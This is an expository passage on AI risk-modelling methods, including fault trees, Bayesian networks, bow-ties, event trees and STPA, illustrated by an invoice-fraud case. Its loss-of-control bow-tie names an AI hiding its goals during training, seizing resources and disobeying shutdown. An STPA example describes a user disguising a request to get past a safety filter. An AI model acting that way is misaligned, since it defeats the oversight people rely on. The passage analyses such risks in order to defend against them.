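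A fault tree's gates also fit this kind of harm badly. If automation raised the top share by 3 points, weaker trade unions by 2 and lower taxes by 1, each cause would contribute part of a 6-point rise. An AND gate would wrongly represent all three causes as necessary, and an OR gate would represent each as sufficient. An economist would use a model that adds up amounts, which is a better tool here than a fault tree.

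Feedback loops, such as the one between automated AI research and weaker scrutiny, are also hard to represent in a fault tree, because an event in the tree can't be among its own causes. Touzet and colleagues describe a method that suits such cases better, System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts model a system as control loops, in which people or programs give instructions and receive feedback, and look for instructions that would be unsafe. Without first deciding where the loop begins, an analyst of a company that automates its research might ask who can stop further automation and whether that person would still hear about problems.

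### Bayesian networks

Analysts usually use Bayesian networks to model causes that fail together. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each effect has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. Analysts can include a shared cause in the diagram and calculate how much it matters.

Suppose 200 of the firm's 1,000 forgeries are convincing copies of real suppliers' invoices and the other 800 are crude. The agent accepts half of the convincing forgeries and none of the crude ones. If shown all 1,000, the employee would approve 80 percent of the convincing forgeries and 17.5 percent of the crude ones.

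| | Convincing forgeries | Crude forgeries | All forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Agent accepts | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Employee would approve | 160 | 140 | 300 |
| Both | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The overall error rates are 10 and 30 percent, as in the original tree, but both checks now fail for 80 forgeries instead of 30. Adding the software flaw brings the expected number of payments to 89. The network also shows why the checks tend to fail together, which suggests another safeguard. If suppliers put a hard-to-copy code on their invoices, and this turned half of the convincing forgeries into crude ones, the expected number of payments would fall to about 50.

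Analysts can also update a network with new evidence. Before the firm knows anything about a particular forgery, there is a 20 percent chance that it is convincing and a 30 percent chance that the employee would approve it. Once the agent has accepted the forgery, it must be convincing, and the employee's chance of approving it rises to 80 percent. For AI risks, the evidence might be a test of a new model's abilities or a report of an incident.

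Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, think shared causes are a serious problem for current estimates of AI risk. Most risk models treat their numbers as independent, which they conclude is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. A fault tree that multiplied the two chances as if they were unrelated would underestimate the risk of a successful attack.

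Several of the paper's authors have developed risk models, including Bayesian networks, and they acknowledge the drawbacks. One is the number of probabilities required. The firm's fault tree needs three, while the network needs six, including the share of forgeries that are convincing, which the firm may have no way of knowing. An effect with three yes-or-no causes needs a table of 8 probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. The number of possible connections also grows, from 10 pairs among five variables to 45 among ten.

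For new AI risks, most of these numbers would have to come from experts, who find it hard to give well-calibrated estimates even for simple questions. Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling the connections can add so much uncertainty that it defeats the purpose of modelling them. The arrows are also assumptions. If the employee approves forgeries mainly because the agent has accepted them, rather than because they are convincing, the firm's network has the wrong structure and the suppliers' codes would help less than it predicts. Touzet and colleagues mention copulas, statistical tools that describe how strongly failures go together without assuming a cause. The firm could use one to get the right number of payments, but not to decide what to do about them.

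Standard Bayesian networks can't contain loops either. An analyst can get around this by copying each variable for each time period. Jackson and colleagues consider this feasible, but every extra period adds probabilities to estimate.

Given these costs, the workshop's participants leaned towards using several simple models instead of one complicated one. Jackson and colleagues argue that models can be useful even when they disagree about the size of a risk, as long as they agree about which safeguards work best. The firm's two estimates, 40 and 89 payments, meet this condition, since improving the agent is a better option than partly repairing the flaw under both. At the end of the year, the firm can also count its losses and see which estimate was closer. Nobody can check a model of a superintelligence catastrophe in this way, so agreement between models is weaker evidence there, especially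 if they all leave out the same cause.

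## Bow-tie diagrams

A fault tree stops at its top event. The firm can use one to estimate how many forged invoices it will pay, but not how much of the money it will get back. A bow-tie diagram has an unwanted event in the centre, with its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. Lines run from each cause to the event and from the event to each consequence, so the drawing is narrow in the middle and wide at both ends.

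Barriers sit on the lines. A preventive barrier, on the left, stops a cause from leading to the event. A recovery barrier, on the right, stops the event from leading to a consequence or makes the consequence less severe. At a fuel depot, an automatic shut-off that keeps a tank from overflowing is a preventive barrier, and a wall around the tank to contain spills is a recovery barrier.

The method comes from the chemical and oil industries. According to *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a handbook by the Center for Chemical Process Safety and the Energy Institute, the earliest known mention is in lecture notes by the chemical company ICI. Shell was the first major company to build the method fully into its business.

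### Event trees

The left half of a bow-tie is a simplified fault tree, and the right half is a simplified event tree. An event tree starts from one event and works forwards through a series of yes-or-no questions about what happens next, usually whether each safeguard works. The tree branches at each question.

Suppose the invoice firm starts checking its bank statement every morning and asks the bank to recall any payment that looks wrong. It notices 25 of the 40 fraudulent payments in time, and the bank recovers the money for 20 of those.

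| Does the firm notice in time? | Does the bank recover the money? | Payments | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20 | $0 |
| Yes | No | 5 | $50,000 |
| No | Nobody asks it to | 15 | $150,000 |
| Total | | 40 | $200,000 |

The yearly loss falls from $400,000 to $200,000, although the firm still pays 40 forged invoices. Someone working from a list of causes would not find this safeguard, because recalling a payment does nothing about weak robustness, overreliance or the security flaw.

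The tree also shows which step to improve. If the firm noticed every payment in time and the bank still recovered four out of five, the loss would fall to $80,000. If the bank instead recovered every payment the firm reported, the loss would fall only to $150,000.

Touzet and colleagues sketch an event tree for AI that begins when a developer releases a model that can create convincing phishing schemes and lacks sufficient safeguards. The tree first branches on whether anyone adapts the model for cyberattacks. If someone does, it branches on whether existing defences detect the new method, and if they don't, on whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread failure of the power grid. A flat list could file all of these under "cyberattacks" without distinguishing them by severity.

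An event tree can include circumstances that aren't safeguards, such as the wind direction after a gas leak, and it shows the paths that end safely. A bow-tie leaves these out and usually has no numbers. CCPS and EI consider this simplicity the bow-tie's main advantage, since managers, maintenance workers and members of the public can all read the diagram.

### The invoice fraud as a bow-tie

The firm's bow-tie has two causes and two consequences. The second consequence arises because a firm that has lost money to criminals may be short of cash on payday.

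| Position | What happens | Barriers on the line |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Criminals submit a forged invoice | The agent checks the invoice; the employee checks it again |
| Cause | Criminals attack the payment software | The software blocks payments that lack approval |
| **Centre** | **The firm pays a forged invoice** | |
| Consequence | The firm loses $10,000 | The firm notices and the bank recalls the money |
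| Consequence | The firm can't pay its staff on time | The firm has arranged an overdraft |

The positions have a logical meaning. Either cause can lead to the event, as with an OR gate, but only if every barrier on its line fails, as with an AND gate. The diagram therefore records that the criminals had to get past both the agent and the employee, which the firm's grid of causes and harms could not show.

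Weak robustness, overreliance and the security flaw are missing from the "what happens" column. In a bow-tie they are weaknesses in particular barriers, and CCPS and EI call such weaknesses degradation factors. Wolters Kluwer (2022), a company that sells bow-tie software, warns that people often list a barrier's failure as a cause, when the cause should be whatever the barrier was meant to stop.

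A bow-tie diagram splits the mechanisms in a list like the MIT repository's into threats and weak safeguards, but the same mechanism can belong to either group. If an AI agent mistakenly paid a genuine invoice twice, its unreliability would be the threat rather than a weak safeguard. Gipiškis and colleagues use the term "risk sources" for both groups.

A recovery barrier can work whatever the cause. If the criminals had a third route that nobody had thought of, and the firm paid 59 forgeries a year instead of 40, the bank could still recover about half the money. The same applies if the firm has underestimated how often the agent and the employee fail together, and pays 89 forgeries a year. Recovery would then save about $450,000 instead of $200,000.

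Recovering stolen money also makes the preventive barriers less valuable. The more robust agent costs $350,000 a year, and it was worth buying when it saved the firm $380,000. Once the bank recovers half of the stolen money, the agent's savings on fraud fall by $150,000. Its total savings are then $230,000, so it is no longer worth buying. A firm that had considered the agent first might have bought it anyway. Firms should therefore compare safeguards on both sides of the diagram together.

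Recovery barriers can reverse some harms, as when a bank returns money, but they are a poor substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible, as with deaths in a pandemic.

### What counts as a barrier

Bow-ties easily fill up with safeguards that wouldn't stop anything. *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (Johnson, Manton et al., 2018), a conference paper about the handbook of the same name, reproduces a drilling contractor's diagram with 20 preventive and 32 recovery barriers. The paper warns that managers who see so many barriers can come to believe an accident is impossible.

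Their remedy is to admit only barriers that are "effective, independent and auditable". An effective preventive barrier can completely stop a cause from leading to the event. An independent one doesn't rely on the other barriers on its line and isn't disabled by the cause itself. An auditable one allows somebody to check that it works. Johnson and colleagues find that these rules typically leave one to five barriers for each cause.

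A barrier that responds to a problem must be able to detect it, decide what to do and act. An emergency valve is a barrier only if it has a sensor and something to trigger it. Training and audits can keep a barrier in working order, but they aren't barriers themselves, because they can't stop an event on their own.

Under these rules, the firm's approval step arguably shouldn't count as a barrier until the employee reads the invoices. The employee can decide and act by refusing a payment, but can't detect a forged invoice without reading it. The step also isn't independent if the employee relies on the agent's judgement. The firm listed this step three times when it documented its safeguards under fraud, robustness and security, but it appears only once on the bow-tie.

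CCPS and EI also recommend giving each barrier an owner who tracks its condition. A barrier is easier to assign than "fraud" or "inequality" because its owner has a specific thing to maintain.

### The choice of centre

The firm could have put "the agent accepts a forged invoice" in the centre. The employee's check would then move to the right and become a recovery barrier, though nothing at the firm would have changed. If "the firm loses money" were in the centre, the bank's recall would become a preventive barrier. Comparing counts of preventive and recovery barriers across diagrams is therefore of little use unless the diagrams share a centre.

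Wolters Kluwer advises choosing an event from which recovery is still possible. This excludes the permanent loss of the money, but the firm must still choose between the agent's mistake and the payment.

Choosing the central event is harder for more speculative risks. Touzet and colleagues give a short example of a bow-tie whose central event is "Human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent."

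| Side | Causes or consequences | Barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Left | The AI develops unexpected capabilities; it rapidly improves itself; it hides its real goals during training | Tests for abnormal behaviour; limits on computing power; tools for inspecting the AI's internal workings |
| Right | The AI pursues its own goals; it acquires resources; a global catastrophe follows | International shutdown protocols; human oversight; plans for responding to incidents |

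The example is useful because it includes plans for what to do after control fails, which a list of causes such as misalignment would leave out. But several of its entries could go elsewhere in the diagram. For example, it lists an AI pursuing its own goals as a consequence of losing control, while many people would call that a cause, and the MIT repository treats it as a risk in its own right.

Human oversight is also an odd recovery barrier for this event, because it may no longer help once people have lost effective control. A shutdown protocol may not work then either. These barriers make more sense if the diagram centres on an earlier event, such as an AI agent disobeying an instruction to stop while people can still cut its power. Tests and inspection tools can detect a dangerous system, but under Johnson and colleagues' rules they form a barrier only together with somebody who will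 act on the results.

These are fair objections to a brief illustration, and a full analysis could address them. But as Jackson and colleagues note, people dispute the structure of catastrophic AI scenarios as well as the numbers, and a full analysis would still face that problem. A refinery's engineers can inspect the pipes that connect a cause to an explosion, whereas a bow-tie diagram for loss of control is closer to a hypothesis about which causal paths exist.

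### Bow-ties drawn by developers

Developers of commercial AI agents have tried the method on more ordinary risks. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams. They worked on agents for tasks such as customer support and managing computer systems, and all had addressed the risks of these products.

Each developer first completed a questionnaire about which risks were relevant to their product. In an interview lasting about an hour, they ranked five of these risks, chose one that their team had tried to reduce, and placed it at the centre of a bow-tie on an online whiteboard. They then added the risk's causes, the controls that prevented each cause from leading to the risk, its consequences, and the controls that reduced each consequence. The interviewer asked about the difficulties and trade-offs of the controls.

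The list of risks included a mechanism (lack of transparency), an event (unauthorised use of the agent) and a harm (job losses). One developer had five risks to rank, including both unauthorised use and the effect on jobs. Bow-tie diagrams of these two risks would be hard to compare, because the first would have plenty of room for harms on the right, while the second would already have a harm at its centre.

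Lee and colleagues group the controls by strategy and don't give separate totals for the two sides. Most of the common controls look preventive. Fifteen developers made their agents more predictable, for example by restricting them to fixed steps or response formats. Fourteen checked the agent's work before relying on it, 11 filtered input or output data, and seven had users confirm or revise the agent's plan.

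Some developers also used recovery controls. A few designed actions so users could reverse them, and some kept backups. But two said not every action was reversible, and another could not prepare a backup for every tool the agent used.

The preventive controls often made the agents less useful. An agent that must ask permission, follow a fixed script or avoid most tools loses some of its autonomy. Twelve developers described a trade-off between reducing risks and maintaining performance. Reversible actions partly avoid this trade-off, because users can correct the agent without restricting it beforehand. That seems a good reason to look harder for recovery controls, at least for actions that people can undo.

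Seventeen of the 35 worried that the controls were unreliable, partly because many of them also ran on AI. A developer might, for example, use one language model to check another. One developer described this as "introducing another point of failure". In bow-tie terms, such a barrier may share the weakness it is meant to guard against, and so fail the test of independence.

The developers also paid more attention to risks that threatened their product's performance or business success than to effects such as job losses. A bow-tie diagram has space for these effects, but somebody has to think of them first, and people who draw diagrams of their own products may leave the same gaps among the consequences on the right-hand side.

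The developers interviewed all came from a single company and already had experience with risks, so other teams may have weaker controls. The interviews also don't test whether drawing a bow-tie helped anyone choose better safeguards than they would have from a list.

### Estimating the whole path

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) quantifies the whole path from an AI system's capabilities to the harm. It calculates the risk of misuse by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

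If the firm's 1,000 forgeries came from 20 gangs that sent 50 each, the yearly loss would be 20 × 50 × 0.04 × $10,000, or $400,000. If AI tools doubled the number of gangs and raised the chance of success from 4 to 6 percent, the loss would triple to $1.2 million. The bank's recall procedure would lower the average loss per successful forgery from $10,000 to $5,000.

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues first describe an attack step by step and estimate each factor for attackers without useful AI. They then choose a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for AI systems. Experts estimate how each factor would change if the attackers had an AI that could solve the tasks up to a certain difficulty. Finally, a computer draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and combines them to produce a range of possible losses.

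The method includes some protection against double counting. The researchers leave out a step if an earlier step already includes the ways it can fail, and experts estimate each step assuming the previous one succeeded. To check whether a cybersecurity expert was reviewing the estimates properly, the researchers also falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent, and the expert objected to all three.

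*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In seven of the nine, the models gave a higher expected yearly loss with the AI available in October 2025 than without AI. Phishing by amateurs had the largest relative increase. If AI could solve all the benchmark tasks, the estimated losses would be significantly higher still.

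The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files or steal data and demand payment. Murray and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lower estimates. The first is that the estimators thought AI tools could hinder skilled attackers. The second is an effect of the method: the estimators gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages.

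Nine human experts made estimates only for ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other scenarios, the team had a language model play five different cybersecurity experts. Where both the humans and the model made estimates, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. AI has also improved a great deal since October 2025.

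The finding that no single factor explained the increase across the nine scenarios may be more robust. AI mainly added attackers in some scenarios and made attacks more successful or more damaging in others. A company that tracked only attack success rates could therefore miss much of the increase.

The researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit, to divide the increase among the factors. Suppose AI doubles the number of attacks and quadruples their chance of success, so losses rise eightfold. Quadrupling is the same as doubling twice, so two thirds of the credit goes to the chance of success and one third to the number of attacks. These shares add up to 100 percent, unlike the attributable fractions for the firm's losses, which added up to 275 percent.

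The shares add up neatly, but they don't measure how much a remedy would reduce losses. If defenders cancelled AI's effect on the chance of success, losses would fall by 75 percent, although that effect's share is two thirds. Cancelling its effect on the number of attacks would cut losses by 50 percent, although that share is one third.

The approach suits attacks, which have a beginning, a series of steps and a victim. Murray and colleagues also intend it to cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but they don't claim it works for more diffuse risks such as disruption of the labour market.

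### Barriers that fail together and diagrams that overlap

Bow-ties can make barriers look more independent than they are. CCPS and EI give the example of a company that spends too little on maintenance, which can weaken many barriers at once. The weakened barriers may be on both sides of the diagram.

Suppose the employee who approves the firm's payments also checks the bank statement. The employee approved 30 of the forged invoices, so sees nothing wrong with those payments the next morning and notices only the 10 that criminals released through the software flaw. If the bank recovers eight of those 10, the firm loses $320,000 a year instead of $200,000. Giving the bank statement to somebody else would cost little and might restore most of the benefit of checking it.

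Each bow-tie also covers only one central event, so the leak of suppliers' bank details needs its own diagram. The agent's robustness affects barriers in both diagrams. Johnson and colleagues consider this an advantage because a set of diagrams can show that one barrier protects against several accidents. Someone who wants to change the barrier for one purpose can then see which other protections the change might weaken.

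But overlapping diagrams can bring back double counting. If the firm drew one bow-tie for the agent accepting a forgery and another for the firm paying it, the same $300,000 would appear on the right-hand side of both. Adding up the losses from different diagrams gives the right total only if no loss appears twice.

Diagrams take time to draw and keep up to date, so some companies reserve them for major accidents. CCPS and EI add that a bow-tie is not a method for finding hazards. The firm would still need a checklist, or something like it, to decide which events to diagram.

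### Harm without a broken part

A consequence can also lead back to a cause. If criminals make $400,000 from the firm this year, they may send twice as many forgeries next year. A standard bow-tie has no line from the right-hand side back to the left.

Critics have long objected that bow-tie diagrams represent accidents as a linear sequence of events. CCPS and EI reply that drawing a bow-tie requires no assumption about how its barriers fail, and that analysts can use other methods to study complicated interactions beforehand. This defence is reasonable for individual barriers but less convincing for loops that run through the whole system, because someone who reads only the finished diagram will not see those loops.

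System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which models a system as control loops, suits these cases better. It treats safety as a property of the whole system, so a system can do harm even when every part works as intended. The analyst decides which losses to prevent, then searches the loops for unsafe control actions. A control action can be unsafe because a controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or stops it too soon. The analyst then works out how each unsafe action could happen and lead to a loss.

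Touzet and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a large language model. An automated policy engine checks the model's outputs against company rules, and a team of people monitors the model after release. A user disguises a request for a laboratory protocol, and the policy engine approves it. The approval is an unsafe control action, and the human team can override it only when it is too late. A malicious user then has step-by-step instructions for making a new pathogen.

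A bow-tie could show the policy engine and the human team as two barriers. The STPA version adds the timing. A team that can recognise a dangerous answer may still be useless if it sees the answer an hour after the user does. The remedy might be to hold back certain answers until a person has read them, which changes how the two controls are connected without changing the quality of either.

At the invoice firm, an analyst would look at the manager as well as the agent and the employee. Suppose the manager sees how many invoices the employee rejects but never learns how many forgeries get through. When rejections are rare, the manager concludes that the checks are mostly unnecessary and gives the employee more invoices to approve. The employee then has less time for each one and rejects even fewer, which the manager takes as further evidence that the agent is reliable.

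Everyone in this loop is behaving normally, and no component has broken. A fault tree would show that the employee approves 30 percent of forgeries, but not why that figure keeps rising. The unsafe control action is the manager's decision to add work when rejections fall, and the missing feedback is the number of forgeries the employee fails to notice. The firm could supply this feedback by mixing a few harmless test forgeries in with the real invoices and telling the manager how many the employee catches.

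STPA doesn't estimate how often a loss will happen, so it can't show by itself whether the test forgeries would save more than they cost. The firm could estimate how often losses would happen with its fault tree, using the employee's error rate before and after the tests begin.
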